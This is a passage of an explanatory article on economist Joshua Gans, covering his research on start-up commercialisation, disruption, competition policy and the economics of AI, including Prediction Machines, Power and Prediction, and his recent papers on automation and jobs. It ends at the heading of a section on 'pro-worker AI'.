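# Joshua Gans: his career and his work on the economics of artificial intelligence

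## Who is Joshua Gans, and what did he work on before AI?

Joshua Gans is an Australian-born economist at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management. Most readers of his work on artificial intelligence discover it through the books *Prediction Machines* (2018) and *Power and Prediction* (2022), which he wrote with his Toronto colleagues Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb. He has also published on whether anyone could control an artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Before this work, he spent most of two decades studying how small firms with new ideas interact with large firms that already have the customers.

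### Training and posts

Gans studied economics and law at the University of Queensland from 1986 to 1989 and won a Fulbright scholarship in 1990, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. Stanford awarded him a PhD in economics in 1995 for a dissertation on economic growth and change, advised by Paul Milgrom, Kenneth Arrow and Avner Greif. By then he was back in Australia, where he had been a lecturer at the University of New South Wales since September 1994. He moved to Melbourne Business School in July 1996, became a full professor there in 2000, and left for his Toronto chair in July 2011 after visits to Harvard and Microsoft Research. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main American network of research economists, made him a research associate in May 2012. Two years later he became chief economist of the Creative Destruction Lab, Toronto's program for early-stage science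 and technology companies. He has also held a fellowship at Melbourne Business School since October 2025, according to the school's *Joshua Gans*. His main honours are the Economic Society of Australia's Young Economist Award in 2007, which Milgrom announced in *Susan Athey and Joshua Gans Win Highest Honors*, and election to the Royal Society of Canada in 2025.

Nearly all his work, on AI or anything else, uses a few ideas. One is game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. For example, a start-up choosing a price has to guess how its larger rival will respond, and the rival has to guess what the start-up will do.

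Another is the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests when theirs differ. Shareholders have this problem with managers. Greif, an economic historian, is known for his work on how medieval Mediterranean merchants kept their overseas trading agents honest. Early in his career, in 1994, Gans wrote a paper on a related question: who in an organization should make which decisions. His co-authors were Scott Schaefer, Susan Athey (another of Milgrom's students) and Scott Stern, who became his most frequent partner in the research on start-ups.

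Complements are goods that people use together, and substitutes are goods that can replace each other. When a good gets cheaper, its complements become more valuable and its substitutes less valuable. Cheap printers, for example, help ink makers and hurt copy shops. Much of Gans's advice to companies applies this idea from first-year economics.

### When should a start-up compete, and when should it sell?

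The Royal Society of Canada's *Class of 2025* (2025) credits Gans with having "pioneered the study of commercialisation strategies for entrepreneurs". A start-up with a working prototype has to choose such a strategy. It can build a factory and a sales force and compete with the incumbent, the established firm in the market. Or it can license the idea to the incumbent, form an alliance with it, or sell itself outright.

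Some innovating start-ups compete with established firms, and others form partnerships with them. The economist Joseph Schumpeter wrote of a "gale of creative destruction", in which firms with new products replace the old ones, and much of the later research assumed that an innovating start-up would compete. In hard disk drives, an entrant pioneered each new generation of the technology, and the market leader changed each time. In pharmaceuticals, biotechnology start-ups made a large share of the discoveries, but none of the ten largest independent drug companies of 1997 had begun in biotechnology. Most of the start-ups had instead formed partnerships with the established firms.

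Gans, Hsu and Stern (2002), in *When Does Start-Up Innovation Spur the Gale of Creative Destruction?*, set out to explain the difference. Their model begins from the thought that a deal should nearly always beat a fight. Rivals cut each other's prices, so two firms in competition usually earn less between them than one firm would alone, and the start-up has to spend money on things the incumbent already owns. Write *M* for the profit of a single firm that controls the market with the new technology, *S* and *I* for what the start-up and the incumbent would earn as rivals, and *K* for the cost of the duplicate factories and sales force. A deal can leave both sides better off whenever

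*M* > *S* + *I* − *K*

As a made-up example, let *M* be 100, *S* and *I* 35 each, and *K* 20. If the two firms compete, the start-up nets 15 and the incumbent 35, for a total of 50. A deal adds another 50. If they split that gain evenly, the start-up gets 40 instead of 15. On this reasoning, a start-up's choice to compete rather than make a deal needs explaining.

The explanation is that the market for ideas works badly. Finding the right partner and negotiating with it costs money, and there will be no deal if this costs the start-up more than the 25 it would gain. A more fundamental problem, which Arrow described in 1962, is that a buyer cannot tell what an idea is worth without seeing it, and no longer needs to pay once it has. In the example above, if the start-up gets nothing when the incumbent copies its idea, it should open negotiations only if its chance of not being copied is better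 than 15 in 40, even when the search for a partner is free.

A patent improves that chance. It increases the inventor's return from either path, but it does more for a deal with the incumbent than for competing against it. So the model predicts that stronger patents will lead to fewer challengers to the incumbent, contrary to the common view of patents.

To test this, Gans, Hsu and Stern surveyed start-ups in 1999 and reported the results in the working-paper version (2000). They collected 141 projects from five high-technology sectors. Of these, 86 had grants from a US federal program for small firms. The other 55 had venture capital and came from companies they had matched to the first group by industry and sales. They got complete answers for 118 projects. They counted a project as cooperative if its revenue came from licensing or selling the intellectual property, or if another company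 had since bought the firm. Just over a third qualified, including more than half of those in biotechnology but only about a fifth of those in industrial equipment.

Holding the other factors at their averages, having at least one patent raised the probability of cooperation by 23 percentage points. High costs of acquiring the necessary manufacturing or distribution raised it by about 18 points, and venture capital backing by about 17. Fewer than 15% of projects ended in cooperation when the firm had no patent and could acquire those assets cheaply, compared with more than 55% when it had a patent and the assets were expensive. SSTI's *Recent Reports & Studies*, a digest for people who work in regional development, described the patent result as "23 percent more likely", as the researchers had. That wording understates the finding, because an increase of 23 points from a base of about a third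 is proportionally much larger than 23%.

The patent result holds up best. If patents merely marked the better inventions, the result would probably run the other way, because earlier research suggested that firms with better inventions are more likely to go to market alone. The venture capital result is weaker, and lost its statistical significance once the researchers controlled for the firm's size or industry. The measure of asset costs is odd. Executives rated how important it was to control manufacturing, distribution, brand and servicing, and the researchers took a top score as a sign that the firm could get the asset at a reasonable price. But an executive might just as well give a top score to something vital that a rival already controls. Every firm in the sample had also got a product to market, so the data exclude ideas that failed for lack of a partner.

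Gans and colleagues' main argument was that when start-ups shake up an industry, the reason is an earlier failure in the market for ideas. Strong patents and plentiful venture capital, which governments promote as help for start-ups, may on average help incumbents keep their position.

### *The Disruption Dilemma*

Gans examined the same contest from the incumbent's side in *The Disruption Dilemma* (2016). Clayton Christensen of Harvard had made the term "disruption" famous in 1997 with *The Innovator's Dilemma*, but by 2016 managers applied it to almost anything, and Gans wanted to define it precisely. In *Tell me what disruption is*, a long review of the book, Azzam (2019) quotes his definition of disruption as what has happened when thriving companies fail "because they continue to make the choices that drove their success". This excludes failures caused by fraud or ordinary bad management.

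Gans distinguished two ways this can happen. On the demand side, as Christensen described, a newcomer sells something that the incumbent's customers consider inferior, the incumbent sensibly ignores it, and the product improves until those customers want it. On the supply side, as the management scholars Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark described, the new product combines familiar parts in a new way. The incumbent may see clearly that it matters and still be unable to make it, because its teams, habits and knowledge are built around the old design. Gans (2016), in *The Other Disruption*, an article for *Harvard Business Review*, used the BlackBerry as his example. Its makers added a touch screen and a better browser soon after the iPhone appeared in 2007, but to compete properly they would have had to rebuild the whole process of making a phone.

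For demand-side disruption, Gans advises that the incumbent can often wait and then buy the newcomer or license its technology, because nobody can know in advance which inferior product will improve. He had evidence for this from his research with Matt Marx and David Hsu on more than fifty years of start-ups in speech recognition. Among entrants that began by competing, those with disruptive technologies were four times as likely to switch to cooperation later as those without. Vlingo, for instance, launched its own speech app in 2010 mainly to prove to phone companies that people would use it, and then moved on to licensing. This fits the earlier study, since a start-up can compete for a while to advertise an idea it wants to sell.

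Supply-side disruption worried him more, because a firm cannot easily fix its own structure with money. Henderson had studied makers of photolithographic aligners, which print circuit patterns onto chips, through four changes of design. Entrants took more than half the market, on average, in their first year with a new design. An incumbent that introduced a new design first gained only 7%. Only Canon held its share throughout. Its engineers worked in close teams that spanned several generations of the technology, so somebody always understood how the whole machine fitted together, while its competitors had organized around components.

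Christensen had told incumbents to set up a separate unit and let it attack the parent's business. Gans thought this often only postpones the trouble, since the parent eventually has to absorb what the unit has made, and the two will fight over it. He preferred to integrate new technology into the whole firm, as Canon did. This leaves incumbents with a dilemma, because a firm cannot keep a technology separate and integrate it at the same time, and integration hurts performance. As Gans put it, "companies that survive best generally don't perform best." Specialized component teams improve the current product faster, and Canon was routinely a few years late with the next one.

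Owning something that customers still need after a disruption can give an established firm more time to adapt. Mergenthaler Linotype, which made typesetting machines that cast type from hot metal, took ten years to bring out its first photographic model. It survived because it owned fonts. A newspaper whose look depended on Helvetica had to get the font from Mergenthaler, regardless of the technology used to set the type.

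Azzam admired the book but questioned this point. Research by Frank Rothaermel and Charles Hill suggests that such assets protect a firm only when they are specialized; in computers and steel, incumbents held generic ones, and technological change destroyed their value. Azzam also doubted that start-ups and incumbents come to terms as regularly as the speech recognition study implies, and pointed to Salesforce, which never did so with Siebel, the older software firm it displaced. There are also few surviving firms to learn from. The case for integration relies heavily on Canon, and it is hard to tell from one company whether its structure or something else saved it.

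### Competition policy, textbooks and the news

In Australia, Gans was at least as well known for his work on competition policy, the law and economics of keeping markets open. He did much of this work with the economist Stephen King. The topics listed in Australian Competition Law's *Expert Profiles* include predatory pricing, natural monopolies and "shopper dockets", the supermarket receipts that entitled Australians to cheaper petrol. He and King wrote in a newspaper in 2003 that the petrol deals were a blow to the average consumer, and they examined the deals in a journal article in 2004. They also wrote about telephone networks and about "access holidays", periods in which the owner of a new network does not have to share it with rivals. Like a patent, an access holiday reduces competition now in return for more investment.

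The US Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission and the Australian competition regulator have retained Gans, according to Creative Destruction Lab's *Joshua Gans*, and he worked on expert testimony in several cases about the abuse of market power.

Many Australian students first knew Gans as a textbook author. With King and Robin Stonecash, he adapted Gregory Mankiw's *Principles of Economics*, a standard American introduction, for Australia and its neighbours, and the adaptation had reached its seventh edition by 2018. He had also written more than a hundred short newspaper pieces by the end of 2008. In 2009 he was contributing daily to two blogs, Core Economics and Game Theorist, according to *What Is Joshua Gans Reading* (2009). The Rotman School of Management's *Joshua S. Gans* lists a third blog, Digitopoly, and *Harvard Business Review* among his regular outlets.

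Gans often looks for the incentives in everyday life. With Andrew Leigh, he studied whether a change in government payments had affected when Australian babies were born, and whether the end of inheritance taxes had affected when people died. *Parentonomics*, published in Australia in 2008, applied similar reasoning to raising children.

In 2020 Gans published two books on the pandemic, *Economics in the Age of COVID-19* and then *The Pandemic Information Gap*. In the second, he argued that the central problem was information: everybody had to stay at home because nobody knew who was infectious. Cheap and frequent testing, he argued, would let most people go back to work. That August he became vice president for economics of a consortium at the Creative Destruction Lab that was trying to bring rapid screening into workplaces.

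## How did he come to the economics of AI, and what do his books with Agrawal and Goldfarb argue?

Gans came to AI through start-ups. Ajay Agrawal, a Rotman professor who studies technology strategy and the financing of new firms, founded the Creative Destruction Lab at the school in 2012. The lab, a not-for-profit, brings start-up founders together with experienced entrepreneurs and investors. Rotman's MBA students work with the companies in a second-year course. As the lab's chief economist, Gans leads the classroom side, using a method for teaching entrepreneurial strategy that he developed with Scott Stern, as Agrawal explained in the University of Toronto's *'We will have raised Canada’s game'*. The students then help real founders make decisions without the neatly organized facts of a written business case.

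One company in the first year was Chematria, now Atomwise, whose founder was applying a new AI technique to drug discovery. While the lab was working with him, a team of Toronto graduate students won ImageNet, a contest in which computers name the objects in pictures. They used deep learning, a type of machine learning, and won by so much that every finalist the following year used it too. Agrawal took both events as signs that the technology would spread across many industries, and decided to give AI start-ups their own stream, though skeptics told him there were too few AI start-ups to fill it.

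He started an annual conference in December 2015 to win over Canadian business. But in his welcome, according to the University of Toronto's *Machine learning and the market for intelligence*, he said that "nobody is certain whether we are on the brink of an AI revolution" or only in a pause between slumps. The AI stream soon doubled the lab's yearly intake from 25 companies to 50, and the next year the lab accepted 100 AI companies.

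### From the lab to the books

The third colleague, Avi Goldfarb, is a professor of marketing at Rotman and the lab's chief data scientist. He, Gans and Agrawal were now meeting AI companies from many industries, and they asked what AI makes cheaper, as economists usually do with a new technology. Gans set out their answer with Agrawal and Goldfarb (2016) in *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence*, a short article that *Harvard Business Review* published online on 17 November. A much longer version, "Managing the Machines", followed on Digitopoly the same week. By 30 December they had an academic draft, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2016), *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, about which kinds of human work the technology would replace and which it would make more valuable.

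Few economists were working on the economics of AI, and most of their evidence came from factory robots. So Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb organized a conference for the National Bureau of Economic Research in Toronto on 13 and 14 September 2017. In their invitation, they asked economists to imagine that the profession's leaders had met in 1995 to plan research on the internet, and proposed to do the same for AI by setting an agenda for the next twenty years. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of deep learning, came to explain what the technology could do. The organizers recalled in their introduction to the conference volume that they wanted informed speculation about open questions more than finished papers. The University of Chicago Press published the volume, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2019, a year after *Prediction Machines* came out.

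### *Prediction Machines*: what happens when prediction gets cheap

In this work, prediction means using available information to produce missing information, which need not be about the future. A program that labels the object in a photograph "safe" is predicting what a person would call it. The book's central claim is that recent progress in AI is almost entirely progress in prediction, so economists can treat it as a fall in the price of prediction.

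When an input gets cheaper, so do the things people already make with it, and people start to use it in new places. For prediction, the existing uses include demand forecasting, inventory management and lending. The 2016 article gave arithmetic as the precedent for new uses. Once semiconductors had made arithmetic cheap, photography moved from chemistry to digital cameras, which rely on arithmetic. Driving changed in a similar way. Engineers had tried to write a rule for everything a vehicle might meet, which can work in a warehouse but not on a city street. They then turned driving into a prediction problem by asking what a human driver would do. Sensors recorded the surroundings of cars that people were driving, and software learned to predict the drivers' steering and braking from the sensor data.

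Small gains in accuracy can matter more than they seem to. In an extract that Outlook Business published, the book reports that the best methods for detecting credit card fraud caught about 80% of fraudulent transactions in the late 1990s and between 98% and 99.9% two decades later. An improvement from 98% to 99.9% cuts the number of mistakes by a factor of twenty, though the book treats these two figures as a before and an after when it gives both as the range for the later period. Good enough predictions can also change how a business works. Amazon waits for an order before it ships anything. If it could predict well enough what each customer wanted, it might do better to ship goods first and take back the ones customers didn't want.

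Cheaper prediction also changes the value of its substitutes and complements. Gans, Agrawal and Goldfarb divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment, action and outcome. In a visit to the doctor, the x-rays and blood tests are the data and the diagnosis is the prediction. Judgment is weighing the side effects of each treatment for the patient, and the treatment is the action. Human prediction is a substitute for machine prediction, so it loses value. London's taxi drivers, for example, spent years memorizing the streets, and then navigation software gave much the same knowledge to anyone with a phone. Data, judgment and action are complements, so they gain value. The machine needs data to learn from, and its predictions are useful only if someone decides what to do about them and acts.

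### Judgment and the umbrella

The complement to prediction that Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb emphasize most is judgment, which they define as working out how much each possible outcome is worth. *Prediction Machines* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) uses the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A rain forecast doesn't help people who don't know how much they mind getting wet or carrying an umbrella.

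In an invented example, carrying an umbrella is a loss of 2, getting wet is a loss of 10, and the chance of rain is 30%. Without a forecast, leaving the umbrella at home means an average loss of 3 (30% of 10), so it is better to carry it every day and lose 2. With a perfect forecast, one carries it only on the 30% of days when it rains, and the average loss falls to 0.6. A forecast that is right 80% of the time, whether or not it rains, predicts rain on 38% of days, including 14% that turn out dry. Carrying the umbrella on those 38% of days adds 0.76 to the average loss, and getting wet on the 6% of days when the forecast misses rain adds 0.6. The total is 1.36, still well below 2.

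If the penalty for getting wet is instead only 1, an umbrella is never worth carrying, even when rain is certain, and the best possible forecast has no value. The value of a forecast therefore depends on the size of that penalty, which somebody has to set using judgment.

It takes one more step to see why judgment should *gain* value as forecasts improve. Let getting wet cost 10 on one day in ten, when there is an important meeting, and 1 on other days. Judgment now means working out in the morning which kind of day it is. These are the average costs:

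| | No forecast | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Without judgment | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| With judgment | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Without judgment, getting wet costs 1.9 on average, less than carrying an umbrella, so a perfect forecast does not help. Judgment saves 0.10 without a forecast and 0.24 with one, so judgment and forecasts are complements.

But this depends on the numbers. If half of all days are important, judgment saves 0.50 without a forecast and only 0.15 with a perfect one, because simply carrying an umbrella whenever it will rain is already nearly right. Better prediction would then make judgment *less* valuable. The book states without qualification that better prediction raises the value of judgment. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) presents a more careful formal model. In it, judgment takes effort because someone must work out the payoff in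 each situation, and prediction and judgment are complements only as long as judgment is not too difficult. When there are very many possible situations, the result depends heavily on whether better prediction lets the firm fully automate the decision.

Commenters on the 2016 article raised a deeper objection. One asked why a machine that can learn to drive by predicting what a human driver would do could not also settle an ethical question by predicting what people would think about it. Another pointed out that a machine that predicts the state of the world, such as rain or a tumor, leaves a person to decide what to do about it, but one that predicts what the person would *decide* replaces them, as in the authors' own driving example. Peter (2019) made a similar argument in a review of *Prediction Machines* on the Bayesian Investor Blog, writing that with enough data and computing power,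 an AI could probably take over most judgment by predicting what a human would say after careful thought.

The authors had partly conceded this. In their article they accepted that some judgment tasks would turn into predictions, although in the book they then stated that only humans provide judgment. Kevin Bryan, a Rotman economist who also helps run the lab, told the podcast Justified Posteriors that judgment is a sliding scale even in that first book, and that he remembered discussing this with the authors in 2016 and 2017. An AI that could tell from your face how much you dislike rain would have taken over that part of the decision. Bryan thinks the limit still holds in practice, because the large language models do not retrain themselves to fit each user. But that is a fact about current products, and the theory gives no reason why judgment should stay with people.

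### *Power and Prediction*: why the change was slow

Few companies were making much money from cheaper prediction. In *Power and Prediction*, a slide presentation of the second book, Goldfarb (2022) cited a survey in which only 10% of firms reported benefits from their spending on AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson had offered one explanation at the 2017 conference, where they examined why measured productivity was growing slowly despite the new technology. They considered false hopes and bad measurement, among other causes, and concluded that the main cause was delay, because firms had not yet developed the skills, processes and business models needed to use the technology. In the previous wave of computerization, firms' investments in these intangibles had been about ten times as large as their spending on hardware.

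*Power and Prediction*, published on 15 November 2022, built on this. Its main historical example is electricity. A steam-powered factory had one big engine, and the machines had to stand where its shafts and belts could reach them. Some owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and left everything else in place, which saved a little on power. The book calls a change like this a point solution. The large gains came decades later, from system solutions. Once each machine had its own motor, an owner could arrange the factory to suit the flow of work and build it where land was cheap. The book places AI in "the Between Times", the period after people have seen what a technology can do and before they have rebuilt much around it.

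Rebuilding is hard because one decision affects others. A restaurant that orders the same amount of food every week wastes some of it. With good predictions of demand, it could order much more one week and much less the next, but its supplier would then have to handle less steady orders. The restaurant gets the full benefit only if the supplier, and perhaps the farmer, also changes. So a company that uses AI for one task may find that the rest of the organization cannot use the better decisions, or suffers from them.

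Many organizations also hide the problem that prediction would solve. *Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection*, a June 2022 working paper by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, distinguishes rules from decisions. People who follow a rule always take the same action, such as carrying an umbrella every day. They then spend money to make the rule bearable, for example on a lighter umbrella, and eventually hardly notice the uncertainty that led to it. Airports do this on a larger scale. Travelers cannot predict traffic or security lines, so they always arrive early, and airports have spent heavily on shops and lounges that make the wait pleasant. Better predictions of the whole trip would let travelers arrive later, which would help them but hurt shop owners. A manager who sees only a well-run terminal may not realize that there is anything to predict.

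The "power" in the title is the power to decide. When one person has to both predict and judge, whoever is good at predicting usually gets to judge as well. Doctors, for example, weigh up treatments partly because they are the ones who can diagnose. AI separates the two jobs, and *From prediction to transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2022), an article based on the book, argues that the right to decide will then move to wherever judgment is still needed. That may be a different person, in a different place or at a different time. A bank that screens card payments by machine needs someone to decide in advance how bad it is to turn away an honest customer, and that decision then applies to millions of payments. Power passes from some people to others, not to the machine, and those who stand to lose it have a reason to resist the new system. Incumbents therefore face the problem Gans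 had studied in *The Disruption Dilemma*, that a firm can see a new technology clearly and still be unable to reorganize around it.

Bryan thinks the second book corrected the first. He believes the authors would now say that the main obstacle to getting value from AI is fitting it into organizations, more than the split between prediction and judgment. He had not yet seen a large established company use AI to do something new and important inside the firm, rather than to do its existing tasks faster.

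### What reviewers made of the books

The press liked both books. The authors' own list, Prediction Machines' *Reviews*, favors praise, but it includes the *Financial Times*, Bloomberg and the economist Robin Hanson, who considered the first book a worthy successor to *Information Rules*, a well-known guide to the economics of the internet. By luck, the second book came out two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and reporters who needed an economist to explain the chatbot called Gans and his coauthors.

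The most substantial criticism came from Laurence Kotlikoff, an economist at Boston University. In *Does Prediction Machines Predict Our AI Future?*, Kotlikoff (2019) complained that the book never clearly defines AI, which makes it risky to say that AI is all prediction. He pointed to self-service checkouts and to payment by phone in Chinese cities, which makes it hard for street vendors to hide income from the tax authorities. Neither involves much prediction, and he thought such changes might matter more to the world economy than driverless vehicles. He also found the book too optimistic about work. Its answer to whether there will still be jobs is "Yes", with examples such as an adult who rides on a self-driving school bus to stop the children fighting, or a guard who travels with a convoy of robot trucks. Kotlikoff suggested that monitors and drones could do both jobs. Peter independently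 made much the same point about the trucks, since self-driving vehicles already carry good cameras. Kotlikoff worried more about demand, because it is unclear who will buy what firms make if they learn to produce without workers. He still recommended the book to business leaders, economists and the public.

The newest challenge is to the idea that prediction is what AI makes cheap. Systems like ChatGPT work by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, but their users get a finished essay or program. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) keeps the books' way of breaking down decisions and adds a second fall in cost, that of *producing* plausible work, which leaves the difficulty of evaluating it all. This seems a fair amendment. Evaluating a draft takes judgment in roughly the books' sense, but cheaper forecasts don't seem to be the main change for someone who used to spend a day writing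 the draft. Bryan is more satisfied with the original. His review essay on seven books about AI, quoted in *Kevin Bryan on the economic impacts of AI* (2025), called it a "particularly compelling framework".

Bryan and Gans are co-founders of All Day TA, a company that turns course materials into an AI teaching assistant, so Bryan is not a disinterested judge. Gans also discloses other interests in the field. In a statement attached to a working paper with Goldfarb, he reports royalties from his books on AI, and paid speaking and consulting that draw on his research. The Creative Destruction Lab pays him as its chief economist. He consults on antitrust and intellectual property through his own company and with Keystone Strategy, and he holds equity and advisory positions in several start-ups.

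None of this makes the argument about prediction wrong, and anyone can check the umbrella arithmetic. But the lab may have affected what Gans and his colleagues noticed. Kotlikoff suspected that they overlooked the duller kinds of AI because they were excited about the companies in their lab, which had surely been chosen for their focus on prediction. Gans also earns money from telling businesses how to prepare for AI, so his claim that they will have to redesign themselves around it is worth testing against evidence from people who do not sell that advice.

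## What does his recent research say about AI, jobs and human judgment?

Gans set out the theory behind the two popular books in a textbook, *The Microeconomics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for advanced undergraduates and graduate students. It is about people making decisions under uncertainty and treats AI as a source of information about the facts that matter to those decisions.

Economists usually treat a new technology as a change in what a given amount of labor and machinery can produce. Maximilian Kasy (2026), in *Book review*, compares this approach with Gans's. For a program that reads medical scans, an economist using the usual approach would ask how many scans each radiologist can now process and what happens to radiologists' pay. Gans would ask how a better diagnosis changes the choice of treatment. Kasy thinks the usual approach has been very fruitful in labor economics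 but isn't specific to AI. Gans's approach helps explain why a good forecast can replace insurance and when a firm should keep a person in charge of a decision. The book Kasy reviews also covers how companies collect data and price AI, and policy questions such as privacy, copyright and biased algorithms.

Kasy calls the book an excellent introduction to how microeconomists think about AI, but he wants economists to read more machine learning research. Machine learning researchers have measured how performance improves with more data and computing power, which helps economists understand how AI is made. They have also proved that many algorithms can learn almost as well under differential privacy, a guarantee that the results barely depend on any one person's data. Kasy concludes that people who withhold their own data do little to stop an algorithm from making predictions about them, because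 it learns patterns from everybody else.

Kasy also thinks Gans gives too little attention to conflicts of interest. Gans emphasizes judgment about what each outcome is worth, while Kasy asks whose objectives count. Social media companies, for example, typically design their algorithms to maximize engagement and advertising revenue. Even if their engineers judge well what serves that goal, the public may still object to it.

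Kevin Bryan, who reviewed books about AI in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2026, told Justified Posteriors that the basic microeconomics of the Toronto books had held up, and that few books from 2023 to 2025 had taught him much that the older ones hadn't. Bryan is Gans's business partner, so Kasy's praise probably counts for more.

### When one task depends on another

In his papers on jobs, Gans also treats AI as a machine that does some of the work. Researchers usually estimate AI's effect on a job by listing the job's tasks and counting those AI could help with. One well-known study found that large language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, and at least half of the tasks of about 19%. Imas complains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that people who hear that a job is "80% exposed" imagine 80% of it disappearing.

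Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, argue that such measures overstate job losses when the tasks in a job depend on one another. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The economist Michael Kremer used it in 1993 to describe production in which the qualities of the steps multiply, so one bad step can ruin the whole product. Gans and Goldfarb add to this model a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. They call this the focus mechanism.

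As an invented example, take a job with three tasks and a six-hour day, where the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. The worker spends two hours on each, and output is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If a machine does one task with quality 2, just as well as the worker did, the worker has three hours for each of the others, and output rises to 2 × 3 × 3 = 18. The table gives output for machines of different quality:

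| Tasks automated | Machine quality 1 | Machine quality 2 | Machine quality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| One | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| Two | 6 | 24 | 54 |
| All three | 1 | 8 | 27 |

Even a machine half as good as the worker raises output slightly if it does only one task. The example also shows why firms may automate more than one task at a time. If a machine of quality 3 costs 22 per task, automating one task loses money because it adds only 19 to output, but automating two is profitable because it adds 46 and costs 44. As machines gradually improve, this firm would go straight from automating nothing to automating two tasks.

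Pay can also rise as the machines improve. If the machines are free and their quality is 2, the firm produces 24 with the worker on one task and 8 with no worker, so it would pay up to 16 to keep the worker. That maximum rises to 27 at quality 3 and 32 at quality 4, then falls to 25 at quality 5 and to zero at quality 6, when the machine does the last task as well as someone who spends all day on it. A commenter on Imas's article predicted a similar pattern, in which workers become more and more valuable until "suddenly, you're not." In his 2026 essay *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans accepts that the effect on wages is harder to predict once full automation becomes credible.

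Imas, who admires the paper, adds two conditions. If workers produce more but customers don't want much more, the firm needs fewer workers. The number of tasks in a job also matters. A firm that automates one task out of twenty still has to pay somebody to do the rest, but automating the only remaining task saves the whole wage, so a firm will spend much more to do that. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants, although consultants score far higher on the usual measures of exposure to AI.

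The multiplication is also an extreme assumption. A surgeon cannot make up for a botched step by doing the others well, but most office workers can hand in a poor time sheet without ruining their week's work. Gans and Goldfarb's criticism of the exposure measures is right for jobs like the surgeon's, but it is an open question how many jobs are like that.

Gans has since relaxed another assumption, that the job itself stays the same. If AI reads the scans, a hospital might have one person both consult with physicians and oversee the software, or hire a specialist for each task. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026), firms can redraw jobs in this way even when AI automates nothing and only makes it easier to hand work over. Protecting a senior job from being split up can then eliminate the junior one. Payroll records may not capture much of this. In *But I Like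 Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* (Gans, 2026), people put extra unpaid time into the tasks they enjoy, so two jobs with the same wage bill can differ in hours and content.

### Better tools and artificial geniuses

A tool that helps people think may help some much more than others. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), named after Steve Jobs's description of computers, models someone improving a piece of work in rounds, as a designer might improve a drawing. Each round takes *opportunity judgment*, which is spotting something to improve, and then the skill to make the improvement. It also takes *payoff judgment*, which is knowing what to do with a result, as a doctor has to know which treatment suits a diagnosis. This is close to what the earlier books called judgment. The work ends when the designer sees nothing more to improve.

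The tool replaces skill in carrying out the work. In the version of the model the paper uses to study wages, someone with half the skill benefits twice as much from the tool, because the same work would take them twice the effort by hand. But people with better opportunity judgment gain more from the tool. Someone who spots the next improvement half the time will make one improvement on average before stopping, while someone who spots it nine times out of ten will make nine. If the tool makes every improvement easier, the second person gains nine times as much.

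Better tools narrow the gaps that come from skill and widen the gaps that come from opportunity judgment. If people differ enough in skill, inequality first falls as the tool improves and later rises. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb use this to explain why computers increased inequality, while many early studies of AI at work found that it helped the least skilled most. They suggest that the AI studies may have captured only the initial fall.

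The evidence for this is thin, as they acknowledge. The closest test they found was an experiment that gave an AI tool to randomly chosen competitors in a university debating contest. Weaker debaters became clearer, while stronger ones improved in credibility, rhetoric and refutation. This fits their claim if clarity depends on skill and the other qualities depend on judgment, but that is an interpretation after the fact. The wage version of the model is also odd, because people respond to the tool by making less effort, and each improvement is exactly as likely to succeed as before. The whole benefit is saved effort, which the model includes in the wage. An employer may not pay people more just because their work has become easier.

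*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) considers much stronger AI, the "country of geniuses in a data center" that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted. In the paper's model, questions lie along a line, with one known answer in the middle. Routine workers extrapolate from the known answer, and their guesses are worthless beyond a certain distance from it. Geniuses work out an exact answer to any question, at a cost that rises with the question's distance from the known answer.

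A manager with few geniuses should use them on questions where routine workers' answers first become worthless, not on the most distant questions. Suppose a routine answer is worth 1 at the center and nothing from a distance of 0.25, while a genius's answer is worth about 0.88 at that distance and 0.5 at the far end of the line, which is 0.5 from the center. Then a genius adds nothing at the center, about 0.88 at a distance of 0.25, and only 0.5 at the far end.

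When AI geniuses arrive, the manager at first gives them questions that human geniuses had been answering, and the humans move to the most novel questions, where their advantage over AI is greatest. Later the manager also reconsiders who should answer the routine questions, and AI may displace routine workers completely if it is nearly as efficient as human geniuses. Human geniuses are safe only if AI falls further behind as questions become more novel, which is already doubtful in mathematics, where AI now proves results that people had not.

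Luis Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, a published comment on the paper, argued that whether people become redundant depends not just on AI's intelligence but also on whether it can finish a task without a person and whether computing power exceeds the supply of worthwhile tasks. If computing power is scarce, people are worth paying because they save it. If it is plentiful but every task still needs a person, everyone has work and wages move closer together. People who know less than the AI lose their jobs only if AI is autonomous and computing power also exceeds the supply of tasks. Even then, firms will keep creating tasks as long as turning a messy need into a clear, checkable job costs less than the AI's work is worth. Garicano gave the example of radiology. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, but nine years later demand and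 pay for them were at record highs because liability and the variety of real cases kept a person involved.

### The dispute over "pro-worker AI"

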